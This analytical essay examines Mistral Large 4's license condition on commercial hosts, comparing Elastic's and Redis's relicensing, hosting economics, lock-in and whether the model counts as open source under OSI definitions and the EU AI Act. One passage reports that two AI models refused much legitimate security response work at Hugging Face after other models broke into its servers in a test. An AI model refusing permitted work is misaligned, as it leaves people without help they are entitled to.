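It's hard to tell how much of this comes from the license. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked at the public accounts of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, all of which had changed licenses. Revenue kept growing after the changes, but no faster than before. Confluent can't be compared this way because its accounts only cover the period after its change.

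The sample is tiny, and nobody knows how the companies would have done under their old licenses. If cloud competition was about to slow MongoDB's growth, keeping that growth steady could be a success. RedMonk, an analyst firm, also disclosed that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp were its clients, though its finding isn't favorable to them. The safest conclusion is that restricting hosts doesn't produce a visible jump in revenue.

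### Elastic, 2021

Elasticsearch is a program for searching large collections of documents and computer logs. Its creator released it in 2010 and later founded the company Elastic around it. In 2015 Amazon began selling a hosted version under the name Amazon Elasticsearch Service. Elastic sued over the trademark and complained, in a piece titled *Amazon*, that the name made customers think the two companies ran the service together.

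In January 2021 Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* announced that from version 7.11, Elasticsearch would no longer be released under Apache 2.0, and users could choose between the SSPL and the company's own Elastic License. The company soon simplified the Elastic License so that it only prohibited users from offering the product to others as a managed service, getting around its license keys, or removing its notices. A host that didn't want to publish the source code of its whole service therefore needed a separate agreement.

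Amazon could avoid both because it already had the earlier code. The following week AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promised to maintain a version under Apache 2.0. It announced that version, OpenSearch, on April 12, 2021, according to The Stack.

According to AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch*, AWS forked Elasticsearch 7.10.2 and did "substantial work" to remove Elastic's branding and commercially licensed features. The first release wasn't ready for production, but AWS expected the software to be ready by the middle of the year. Red Hat, SAP, Capital One and Logz.io supported the project. AWS also renamed its hosted service and kept it compatible with the old one so that customers wouldn't have to rewrite their programs.

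#### The return of an open source option

In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third license option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Elastic wrote that the 2021 change had been painful but "it worked", since Amazon was now committed to its own fork and most of the market confusion was gone. It also said it had expected a fork all along.

This verdict is fair about the name, which had been one of Elastic's main grievances, but less convincing about money. Elastic had also complained that cloud companies diverted funds it would have reinvested in the product, and the license didn't make Amazon pay. Amazon kept its hosted search business and no longer needed Elastic's new code.

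The AGPL lets a host sell Elasticsearch without publishing its whole service, as long as it publishes any changes it makes to the program. So Elastic gave up most of the restriction when its largest rival had little reason to take advantage of the change.

### Redis, 2024

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that applications can fetch it quickly. It used to be released under the three-clause BSD license, which is permissive and about as short as the MIT license. On March 20, 2024, Redis (2024), the company behind the program, announced that versions from 7.4 onward would be offered under either the SSPL or the Redis Source Available License, at the user's choice. The latter forbids users to commercialize the software or provide it to others as a managed service.

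Redis said cloud companies would be able to deliver version 7.4 only after agreeing to licensing terms with the company. Of the three cases, this is the closest to Mistral's condition.

Redis was more generous on several points that are unclear in the published accounts of Mistral's license. It said its concern was competitive offerings, meaning products sold to third parties that contain its code and significantly overlap one of its own commercial products. A cloud company may run Redis for its own accounts department, and "internal" use includes use by affiliates and subsidiaries. If a company's product becomes competitive only because Redis later launches a similar one, the company may keep using the version of Redis it already has. A similar promise from Mistral would benefit a startup with a chat product built on Mistral Large 4.

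Microsoft agreed to work with Redis under the new terms, but most of its competitors didn't. Eight days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that houses open source projects, launched Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4 that kept the BSD license. AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap supported it. Several longtime Redis contributors moved to the new project, including Madelyn Olson of AWS, who had spent four years on the core team.

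#### How many people moved

AWS's *Valkey turns two* gives the most detailed adoption figures. By 2026, users had downloaded Valkey more than 100 million times from Docker, a service for distributing packaged software, and different cloud companies offered more than ten hosted versions. Tens of thousands of AWS customers had moved hundreds of thousands of clusters, or groups of servers, to Valkey.

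AWS helped found Valkey and sells it, so it has an interest in presenting the fork as a success. The download figure also overstates adoption, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The clusters are better evidence, since each is a working installation, but they only cover customers of a company that wanted them to move. Percona's *Adoption Trends Through a Valkey Lens*, a mid-2024 survey of 151 IT professionals, found that 75% of Redis users were considering migration. Percona also has a commercial interest, since it sells support for Valkey, and users who were considering migration may not migrate.

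Foster is more cautious than either company. She finds that the forks have taken at least some users from the original projects, but thinks it is too early to tell which will succeed in the long run.

Redis added the AGPL as an option on May 1, 2025, less than 14 months after the change. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) wrote for the company that the restrictive license had "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt relations with the Redis community. He is right if the goal was to stop AWS and Google from profiting from Redis's work. But in 2024 the company had offered cloud companies new versions in return for an agreement, and AWS and Google, two of the largest, used their own fork instead.

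### Why hosts can't fork Mistral Large 4

Amazon and Google could turn down the new terms because they already had a recent version they were allowed to sell. Mistral Large 4 has no such version because its weights were released with the hosting condition.

The nearest substitute for Large 4 is Mistral Large 3, which any host may train further and sell. Valkey was almost identical to Redis when it launched, but Large 3 is a smaller model from the previous generation, so a company that took it over would have to improve it before it could compete.

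Catching up with a database also differs from catching up with a model, because programmers can divide a database into small jobs. One person can speed up the memory handling while another adds a command. AWS counted more than 225 contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, and over 1,500 proposed changes in two years. Each company that depends on the fork can pay a few engineers and get everyone else's improvements too.

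Work on a model's weights is harder to divide among contributors than work on code. Nobody can read through a trillion numbers and correct the ones responsible for a bad answer, and two companies that each train a copy further can't reliably combine the results the way programmers combine changes to code. Big improvements need a large training run that somebody has to pay for as a whole.

Mistral's initial training run for Large 4 used 3,800 GPUs for about two months, or roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the hardware alone would cost more than $16 million, not counting staff, data, failed experiments and later training. A few cloud companies could easily afford this, but they would have a new model of their own rather than a fork of Mistral's.

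This should put Mistral in a stronger position than Elastic or Redis. Amazon responded to their licenses by backing forks of their software, but it reportedly agreed to share revenue on Kimi K3. That model, however, was in exceptional demand.

### Why hosts may not need to

A company that switches databases has to copy all its records without losing any. Its programs also contain many requests written for the old database, so it has to test each of those programs with the new one. For this reason, AWS worked to keep OpenSearch compatible with Elasticsearch and built DocumentDB to imitate MongoDB.

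Replacing a model is usually a much smaller project than moving a database. The model stores none of the customer's records, and many hosts use similar APIs, so the customer may only have to change an address and a model name in the code. Customers still have to check that the new model handles their tasks, and prompts that worked well with one model can work badly with another. A customer who had fine-tuned the old model would have to fine-tune the new one too.

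Models also go out of date quickly. Redis was about 15 years old when its license changed, and its users expected to depend on it for many more. Mistral replaced Large 3 in less than eleven months and deprecated Medium 3.5 after six. A host that can't reach an agreement over Large 4 can offer another model now, and probably a better one next year, rather than maintain a copy of Large 4 for a decade.

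Mistral's real competition is therefore the other models that hosts can get, such as GLM-5.3. A host has no reason to pay Mistral more than the extra money it would earn by offering Large 4 instead of the best free alternative. That could be a substantial amount if customers specifically want a European model, but it may be close to nothing if they only want good answers at a low price.

### Which lessons carry over

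RedMonk's finding on revenue is a warning for Mistral. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis restricted products that many companies already relied on, and there is still no clear sign that the restrictions helped the two with public accounts grow faster. Large 4 was new when Mistral restricted it and had no established users to retain.

The criticism that Elastic and Redis faced applies only partly to Mistral. The Open Source Initiative complained that volunteers had improved Elasticsearch under Apache 2.0 and then found their work in a product with a proprietary license. Mistral trained Large 4 itself, and everyone who uses Large 3 keeps the rights they had. But a model also benefits from outsiders, such as the programmers who make vLLM run it efficiently. If fewer companies may sell access to Large 4, fewer have a reason to pay for that work.

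Customers who run the model themselves face a risk that the computer scientist Dirk Riehle describes for software with restricted licenses. If the developer stops offering new versions on free terms, users are left with an aging version that is hard to build a community around. Mistral has already stopped publishing the weights of its current Codestral model. If it did the same with the successor to Large 4, a bank running Large 4 could keep using the old weights, but no independent company could sell a hosted and improved version without Mistral's permission. The bank would probably switch to another developer's model, which would be inconvenient but easier than replacing a database.

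The decisions by Elastic and Redis to restore an open source option also suggest that Mistral could let everyone host Large 4 once it has a successor, and would lose little by doing so. Some software licenses lift their restrictions automatically. The Functional Source License, for example, turns into Apache 2.0 or MIT two years after each release. The published accounts of Mistral's license mention no such clause, and two years would be a long wait for a model, more than twice the time between Large 3 and Large 4.

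## What the condition changes for hosts and their customers

The day after Mistral published the weights of Large 4, customers could use the model without running it themselves through four services, according to Cornelißen: Mistral's own API, OpenRouter, an NVIDIA endpoint and Microsoft Foundry.

### Who offers Large 4

A company that offers a model doesn't always run it, and the hosting condition mainly affects the company that does.

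| Place | Who probably runs the model | Is a license from Mistral needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral's API | Mistral | No, Mistral owns the model |
| OpenRouter | Mistral | No, if OpenRouter only forwards requests |
| NVIDIA's endpoint | NVIDIA | Yes, if a free trial counts as commercial |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, Mistral or another host | Yes, unless Mistral runs it |

Only the first row is certain. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* that Mistral served the preview from its own European data centers. OpenRouter sent requests for Large 3 only to Mistral, so it probably does the same for Large 4. NVIDIA's endpoint is most likely a free trial, like the one its *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* describes for an earlier Mistral model. Customers can use a trial to test a model but can't depend on it to run a product.

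The Foundry listing is harder to interpret because Microsoft may run Large 4 itself or may be offering a service that another company runs. Kimi K3, for example, reached Microsoft's customers through Fireworks.

Press coverage of the release mentions no license deal with NVIDIA or Microsoft and no price for one. Both companies probably have some agreement with Mistral, since they were ready within a day of the release. In August, Mistral had also promised to keep offering its models through partners (*In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026).

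Amazon, Google, Fireworks and Together AI aren't on Cornelißen's list. The list comes from a short news article and may be incomplete, and other hosts may have joined since. Still, Amazon's absence is notable because Amazon offered Large 3 on the day Mistral released it.

Amazon and Mistral can reach agreements about restricted models. On November 20, the price tracker ModelIndex listed Amazon as a seller of Pixtral Large (*Pixtral Large 2502 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). Mistral published that model's weights only for research, so Amazon almost certainly needed Mistral's permission to sell access. Amazon may only need more time to add Large 4. It took about eight weeks to add Kimi K3, and eight weeks after the Large 4 release is December 24.

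Some mathematicians can also use Large 4 through Open Math OS, a workspace where mathematicians and AI agents share projects. Maier reported in November that the SAIR Foundation had added the model, which only approved teams can use there. If the foundation runs the model itself and has no commercial purpose, it doesn't need a license from Mistral.

### Did the license reduce the number of hosts?

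About half a dozen companies, including Mistral, have offered Large 3 as a hosted model. Cornelißen's list for Large 4 suggests three at most. The difference is consistent with the license keeping hosts away, but it could have other causes.

Large 3 has been available for a year, and Cornelißen made his list one day after the Large 4 weights came out. Large 4 also takes up over 50% more memory than Large 3, although this matters less to hosts with recent hardware. The vLLM guide to Large 3 recommends four B200 GPUs for the compressed version, and the compressed version of Large 4 can also run on four.

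Demand may matter more than either. Large 4 ranked tenth of the 23 models that Maier compared on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so a host with limited GPUs might not offer it even if the license were free. A host that asked Mistral for a license and was refused or quoted a price it couldn't afford would be better evidence of the license's effect, but no such case is public.

### The price barely changed after the preview

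According to Cornelißen, the list price at the start of the preview was $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens. The price is now $0.70 and $2.10, so Mistral appears to have halved it when it released the weights.

Customers were already paying about half the list price during the preview. Mistral's documentation from October 6 showed $0.68 for input and $2.09 for output, next to list prices of $1.36 and $4.18. ModelIndex recorded the lower figures the next day in *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Mistral therefore raised the price by two cents for input and one cent for output.

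A finished task may still cost less than before. Mistral reports that the released model used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. For a job that took a million output tokens in the preview and takes 700,000 now, the output cost has fallen from $2.09 to $1.47.

ModelIndex still showed $0.70 and $2.10 on November 20. The site appears to show the lowest price among the sellers it tracks, so probably none of them was charging less than Mistral three weeks after the release.

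### Eight GPUs or four

Reports of the hardware Large 4 needs seem to disagree, mostly because they describe different versions of the model. For the standard version, Cornelißen cites documentation that recommends eight B300 GPUs. Four B300s have up to about 1.15 terabytes of memory in total, enough to load the 1.06 terabytes of weights but with little space left for customers' conversations.

The compressed version needs only four GPUs. Cornelißen names the GB300, while Stanciuc names the B200 or B300. A GB300 combines B300 GPUs with an NVIDIA processor, so the two reports are consistent. Four B200s have a little over 700 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 100 gigabytes after loading the 610-gigabyte compressed model. A host with many customers would want the extra memory of the B300.

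### A small host's income from Large 4

A host that processes 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a day and charges the same as Mistral would take in $700 for the input and $420 for the output. That is $1,120 a day, or about $409,000 a year.

If this is the host's whole revenue and it has no affiliates, its revenue is about 2% of the $20 million threshold in the Kimi K3 license. The host could sell access to K3 without an agreement until its revenue had grown almost fiftyfold. To sell access to Large 4, it needs a license from Mistral before its first sale.

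Mistral hasn't published a price for that license. Moonshot reportedly asked the largest cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. At 30%, this host would pay about $123,000 a year, but Mistral may charge more, less or a flat fee.

A share of revenue is expensive for a host because the host owes it even when it makes no profit. After giving up 30% of its revenue, a host would have to charge $1.00 for input and $3.00 for output to keep as much per token as before, while Mistral could go on selling the same model for $0.70 and $2.10.

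The host's revenue would probably be lower than $409,000, because customers often send the same text repeatedly and get a discount for it. According to OpenRouter's figures, Large 3 customers pay an average of $0.377 per million input tokens, compared with a list price of $0.50. This is consistent with about 27% of the input getting the 90% discount for recently processed text. If the same share of the example host's input were discounted, and the host copied Mistral's discount for Large 4, its revenue would fall to about $346,000.

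Hardware is a bigger problem for the host than the discount. Digital Matters roughly estimates that a host must sell $92,000 worth of tokens a month to cover the rent on an eight-GPU server. This host takes in only about $34,000. Running the compressed version on four GPUs might halve the rent, but the host would still lose money. The license fee would become its main concern only if it had cheaper machines or several times as much traffic.

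A fee would also raise the amount of traffic a larger host needs to break even. If the server costs $92,000 a month and Mistral takes 30%, the host has to sell about $131,000 worth of tokens a month.

### Mistral is a host too

A host that wants a license for Large 4 has to ask Mistral, a competitor that sells access to models from its own data centers. Mistral expanded that business shortly before it released Large 4.

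In August 2026, Mistral announced that customers could choose whether it processes their requests in Europe or the United States, though some data may still go to subcontractors elsewhere. It also introduced a priority service with guaranteed availability for customers who can't tolerate interruptions. In Mistral's price list from that month, its enterprise service, which includes regional controls, guarantees and support, costs 75% more than the list price for some APIs. At that rate, Large 4 would cost about $1.23 for input and $3.68 for output, if Mistral offers it on those terms.

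An independent European host would want to sell the same things. It might not be able to beat Mistral's basic price, but it could offer services such as phone support at night or a guarantee that data never leaves Germany. Mistral's surcharge suggests that some customers pay well for such services, which gives Mistral a reason to be selective about which hosts it licenses.

Mistral also sells access to other developers' open models. It started with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and has since added GLM-5.3. It planned to run third-party models on the same infrastructure and with the same service commitments as its own.

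GLM-5.2 is under the MIT license, so Mistral can host it without asking or paying Z.ai. Mistral is using a freedom that it doesn't give other hosts for Large 4. This isn't improper, since each company chose its own license, but it weakens any claim that hosts in general should pay for models they didn't train.

### Should hosts have to pay?

Maier calls the hosting condition "a reasonable business choice". The economic argument for it is that a host has no training costs to recover, so it can undercut Mistral and still make a profit. Mistral could then lose its API customers to companies that contributed nothing to the model, and have less money to train the next one.

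Mistral has less money than its largest competitors to absorb such a loss. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Dotson that Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years, while other labs had raised hundreds of billions. Customers may also benefit if fees from hosts let Mistral keep giving the weights to everyone else for free. A bank that runs its own copy is better off with a license that charges only hosts than with one that charges banks, or with no release at all.

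A separate license could also help with safety. Mistral can't make someone with a private copy install its planned safeguard updates, but it could require licensed hosts to install them. This would protect the public from misuse by those hosts' customers, though not from attackers who run the weights themselves.

There is little evidence so far that unrestricted hosting would have hurt Mistral. Any company could sell access to Large 3, yet the large clouds matched Mistral's price instead of undercutting it. A more popular model might have attracted more competition, though.

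One argument against the condition is that it could hurt customers by reducing competition. If several companies can sell the same model, a customer can leave one that raises its price or has frequent outages. When Mistral decides who may sell the model, it can limit the number of sellers, and any fee it charges them makes it harder for them to undercut Mistral's own price.

Hosts also depend on Mistral's continued consent. A host has to pay for machines, engineers and finding customers, and it needs to know it can sell the model long enough to recover the cost. If its agreement with Mistral lasts one year and its server lease lasts three, Mistral can negotiate the renewal from a strong position. The host could run another model on the machines, but it might lose the customers who came for Large 4. It also probably couldn't force Mistral to renew, because European competition law generally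 requires only dominant companies to deal with their rivals, and Mistral is far from dominant.

Small European hosts have a particular reason to complain. Cornelißen points out that the condition also applies to them, and the other three companies on his list are all American. In an interview for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called Large 4 "a turning point for Europe" and argued that Europe could now build an ecosystem around AI models as well as applications. European hosts would be a natural part of that ecosystem, but they can sell access to Large 4 only if Mistral agrees.

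The arguments for charging hosts are strongest when the hosts are large cloud companies. These companies have millions of customers, can easily pay, and could take a lot of business from Mistral. They also have lawyers who regularly negotiate licensing agreements.

The arguments are much weaker for small hosts, which could pay Mistral very little. At the illustrative 30% share, more than 130 hosts like the one in the example would have to pay for a year to cover the roughly $16 million in GPU time estimated earlier for Mistral's initial training run. Negotiating with each of them would also cost Mistral money. With a revenue threshold like Moonshot's, Mistral would probably give up little income, though some small hosts might sell Large 4 for less than Mistral does.

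### Does Large 4 protect customers from lock-in?

Mistral presents open weights as protection against lock-in, where switching suppliers is very difficult or expensive for a customer. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries, who worry about losing access to closed models. Once the weights are public, he said, "it's impossible to cut off access".

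Customers who rely on a hosted model can lose access to it. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Customers had no copy of the weights, so they had to wait or switch to another model.

#### A customer with its own hardware

Stock's claim is almost completely true for a bank that has downloaded Large 4 and runs it on its own servers. Mistral can't delete the file from those servers, and the bank can keep using the same version for years. This is valuable because, as Ortiz points out, even a forced move to a better model can break systems that a company built around the old one.

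Mistral's cofounder Guillaume Lample told Ortiz that companies can't base their cyber defenses on a model that "might disappear one day, or might be too limited". A model can be too limited if it refuses legitimate work that resembles an attack, as Hugging Face found in July. After OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test, two Anthropic models refused much of the response work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. A bank with its own copy of Large 4 could train it to refuse less.

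The bank still depends on other companies for chips, spare parts and perhaps engineers. It may also have to buy access from Mistral when its own servers are full, because few other companies sell access to Large 4. It would lose its rights under the license if any company in its group started a MaaS business. These limits are modest compared with those of depending on a closed model.

Mistral wrote in August that most of its customers run its models in their own data centers and cloud environments. Customers who rent cloud machines have nearly the same protection as the bank, because they can move their copy of the weights to another cloud if the first raises its prices.

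#### A customer without hardware

If a small software company buys tokens from Mistral's API, Mistral can raise the price, limit the company's use or retire the model, just as a closed developer can.

With Large 3, the company could switch to Amazon or Microsoft, which charged the same, by changing little more than an address in its code. With Large 4, it has fewer hosts to choose from, and each probably depends on Mistral too. If Mistral retired the model from its own API, its agreement with Microsoft would determine whether Microsoft could keep offering it. The terms of any such agreement are secret, so customers can't plan around them.

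The license also allows the company to rent a server and run the weights itself, but this may be too expensive. If the company spends $5,000 a month on tokens, a server at $92,000 a month would cost more than 18 times as much. Mistral therefore has little reason to fear that a customer of this size will switch to running its own copy. Ortiz notes that the model may be impractical even for some universities to run.

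Because the weights are public, the small company could still run Large 4 on a rented server if its supplier cut it off, which it couldn't do with a closed model. Renting one for 19 days, roughly the length of Anthropic's suspension, would cost about $60,000, assuming a server was available at the same rate for such a short time. Most small companies would rather use another model for three weeks, but a hospital or a payment processor whose systems work only with Large 4 might pay for the server.

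#### Long contracts and Chinese models

Mistral also sells a product that could tie customers to it more closely. Under the European Compute Units it introduced in August, companies commit for several years in return for capacity in data centers that Mistral builds. They can use it for any product on Mistral's computing platform, so they aren't tied to one model. But a company that has committed to pay for five years can't easily take its business elsewhere, whatever the license on the weights allows.

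Stock also warned that Chinese models might become subject to export controls. That is a good reason to worry about future Chinese models, but a weaker one for models already released, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 either.

For a customer without hardware, the GLM-5.3 license gives better protection against lock-in. Any host with less than $10 billion in group revenue can sell access to that model without asking Z.ai, so a customer that is unhappy with one host can look for another. Some customers can't use a Chinese model because of their own rules or because they fear hidden behavior, a risk Stock also raised. If they want an open Mistral model that several independent hosts can sell, the older Large 3 is still the safer choice.

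## Whether Mistral Large 4 can be called open

Mistral Large 4 is open-weight because anyone can download its weights. It isn't open source under either of the Open Source Initiative's two definitions, and its license almost certainly fails the legal test in the European Union's AI Act. The table compares Mistral Large 4 with Mistral Large 3, which has a permissive license.

| Standard | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4 |
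| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can download the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Open Source Definition | License passes | License fails |
| Open Source AI Definition | License passes; data and training code fail | License, data and training code all fail |
| EU exemption for open source models | License qualifies; the amount of training could still rule it out | License almost certainly doesn't qualify |

### What Mistral and the press called it

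Mistral titled its release page "Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight" and ranked the model among the most capable "open models". But the page's address ends in "oss", the usual abbreviation for open source software. Dotson also quotes two Mistral executives, Pierre Stock, who called the release "ML4 OSS", and Arthur Mensch, who said that "open source is essential" to keep the best AI from ending up with a few companies.

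Mistral had already mixed the terms in its preview announcement, where one sentence compared Large 4 with the strongest "open-source models" in the world and with "any open-weight model" from the US or Europe. The first group presumably includes Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Mistral used as comparisons elsewhere, but neither has an open source license. An older Mistral documentation page begins "We open-source" and then lists models under the Non-Production and Research licenses, which allow no ordinary business use.

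Some journalists went further than Mistral's announcement and called the model open source. Deutscher (2026) did so in the headline *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* on October 6, more than three weeks before anyone outside Mistral could download the weights or read the license. Stanciuc used only "open weights" and "open model".

On October 9, Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI, compared Mistral's announcement with the company's documentation (*Mistral Large 4*, 2026). The announcement used "open-weight" or "open weights" six times, while the documentation listed both the weights and the license as "Coming soon". Every other open model in Mistral's catalog had a named license, but Large 4 had only the label "OPEN".

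Le Recul didn't accuse Mistral of lying, because the announcement also promised the weights by the end of the month. Until Mistral released them, though, "open-weight" described only what the company planned to do.

Le Recul also found an error on Mistral's pricing page. According to the page, open-weight models such as Mistral 7B are under Apache 2.0 for research and individual use, but companies need a license from Mistral for commercial deployments. Apache 2.0 already lets anyone use the models commercially, so a company that trusted the page might have paid for a license it didn't need.

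### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative adopted the Open Source Definition in 1998. To meet the definition, a software license must satisfy all ten of its criteria.

The first criterion is free redistribution. A license may not stop anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger collection, or require a fee for doing so. Most companies can redistribute Large 4, even for money, but a company with a MaaS business needs Mistral's permission to do so commercially, because the hosting condition covers any commercial use.

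Two more criteria prohibit discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavor. The definition gives the example of a license that bars businesses from using a program. Selling access to models is a field of endeavor, and the companies that do it are a group. Published accounts of Mistral's license leave some doubt about whether the condition covers every company that hosts models or only those that host Large 4, but the license fails these criteria either way.

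The license most clearly fails the seventh criterion, which requires the rights in an open source license to apply to everyone who receives the program, without their needing an additional license. Mistral's condition requires companies that sell access to the model to get one. The Initiative refused to recognize MongoDB's license, even though a host could satisfy it on its own by publishing its code.

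Mistral can reply that the Initiative has no trademark in the words "open source", and that the license's name, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, doesn't include them. But programmers and company lawyers have relied on the Initiative's definition for more than 25 years. Many companies let their staff install open source software with little or no legal review, because they expect such licenses not to contain a clause like this one. Someone at a cloud company who read "OSS" and skipped the review could break the license on the first day.

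### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Definition requires source code, the form of a program that programmers edit. A model has no exact equivalent, since nobody edits a trillion numbers by hand, so the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

The Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data.

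The developer has to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover all the data, including data that the developer can't share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. It must also list the datasets that others can download or buy. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself, though some free software advocates wanted that requirement.

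Large 4 fails on the license because hosts have to ask for permission. It also fails on data, because what Mistral says about the training data is far from enough to rebuild the model. In its preview announcement, Mistral said that a significant share of the data was multilingual, covering more than 160 languages, and in the release post it promised "clear lineage from inception to release". Cornelißen reported on October 30 that a detailed technical report was still to come, so Mistral could fill part of this gap later.

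Mistral is less likely to publish the training code. The company says it trained Large 4 in the same environment that it sells to customers as Mistral Forge. Publishing the code would mean giving away another product.

Large 3 meets the license requirement but not the other two. Mixtral, an earlier Mistral model, also failed when the Initiative tested its draft definition on existing models in 2024, even though it was under Apache 2.0. Returning to Apache 2.0 would therefore make Large 4's license open source, but it wouldn't make the model open source AI.

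In the Initiative's tests, several models met the definition, including Pythia and OLMo, both from nonprofit groups. But no company has yet published this much about a model the size of Large 4. Commercial developers usually keep the data secret to protect their methods from competitors and to avoid giving copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

### The European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index, a research project funded by the Dutch Research Council, grades models on separate criteria instead of labeling them open or not. On December 2, 2025, the day Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) wrote for the index that Mistral had kept its training data "under wraps". The piece also accused Mistral of "open-washing", or presenting a product as more open than it is, by treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing.

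The wording of the announcement supports him. Mistral AI wrote of "open-sourcing our models" and placed Large 3 among "open-source models", although it also used the more careful phrase "permissive open weight models". Microsoft went further with the heading "Fully Open and Apache 2.0 licensed".

The European Open Source AI Index's entry, *Mistral Large 3*, rates the model well on three criteria, because Mistral published the weights of both the base model and the finished one, and the license is Apache 2.0. The index found no information on the data for either stage of training, no training code, no research paper and no datasheet. It says the model card is mostly about how to run the model.

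The entry's link to the model card goes to the page for another company's model, MiniMax-M2.5. The entry also reports no information on hardware, although Mistral had announced that it used 3,000 H200 GPUs. Neither mistake affects the main finding about data.

The April 2026 version of the index covers 123 models, apparently ordered from most to least open. Large 3 comes 97th, below Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Meta's Llama 4, which has a much more restrictive license than Large 3's Apache 2.0. Many models probably have equal scores, so the exact position means little. But Large 3 is in the bottom quarter despite having one of the most generous licenses available, which shows how much weight the index gives to documentation.

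That version predates Large 4. By the same criteria, Large 4 would lose points for its license, but its other scores would probably change little unless the technical report describes the data. The index is therefore a poor measure of the hosting condition's effect, because it mostly measures secrecy about training, and Mistral was about as secretive when it used Apache 2.0.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Since August 2, 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include every large language model discussed here. Article 53(2) exempts developers from some of these duties if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence" and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

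#### What the exemption is worth

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an exempt developer doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or provide documentation to companies that build the model into their products. An exempt developer from outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there, which could matter to Moonshot or Z.ai but not to Mistral, a French company.

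Every developer, exempt or not, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, so Mistral must disclose some information about Large 4's data whatever the model's license. The summary doesn't have to be detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the model, so it wouldn't satisfy the Open Source AI Definition.

Losing the exemption means that a developer has to disclose more about its model. The documentation for the authorities covers the training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The documentation for product makers has to include the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. A software company that builds Large 4 into its product should therefore be able to get information that the developer of an exempt model could withhold.

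#### Whether the license qualifies

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the exemption narrowly. A license may require users to credit the developer and to share copies and modified versions on the same terms. Apart from these requirements and narrow safety terms, it should allow use "without any restrictions".

The Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a license. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide, *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, mentions two of them: limits to research or non-commercial use, and thresholds based on the number of users. The Large 4 license has neither. It also doesn't ban passing the model on, which is a third example.

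The remaining example is a requirement "to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases". This is very close to what Mistral requires of hosts. Mistral could argue that its condition depends on a company's line of business, not on a use case, but the general rule against restrictions covers both.

To qualify, a developer also can't require payment for access, use, modification or distribution. Mistral can sell its own API alongside free weights, since nobody has to buy it. But the Commission also counts some forms of dual licensing as monetization, such as allowing free academic use but charging for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. Mistral's terms are more generous, because most commercial users pay nothing, but requiring hosts to buy a license works in a similar way.

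Developers may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but the restriction has to be proportionate and can't unfairly target particular categories of users. Z.ai might defend its security review for GLM-5.3 on this ground, though a review that applies only to the largest hosts would be hard to justify. Mistral has given no safety reason for its hosting condition.

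The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Mistral would take a real risk by relying on the exemption.

#### Whether Large 4 is over the compute threshold

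Even a model under Apache 2.0 loses the exemption if it has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations (additions or multiplications).

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to correct the weights. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 294 billion operations. At that rate, training would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. With the embeddings and output layer included, the model uses 52 billion parameters and would reach the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens.

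The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their parameters for every token. If Mistral applied it to Large 4's full 1.05 trillion parameters, the model would reach the threshold after only 1.6 trillion tokens, but most of the operations counted would never have taken place. The Commission's general rule is to count the operations in each pass through the model, which supports using the smaller number.

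Mistral doesn't appear to have published Large 4's training token count. Thirty-four trillion tokens is a lot of text but not implausible, since one of the Commission's worked examples is a small model trained on 36 trillion. At 36 trillion, Large 4 would be about 6% over the threshold.

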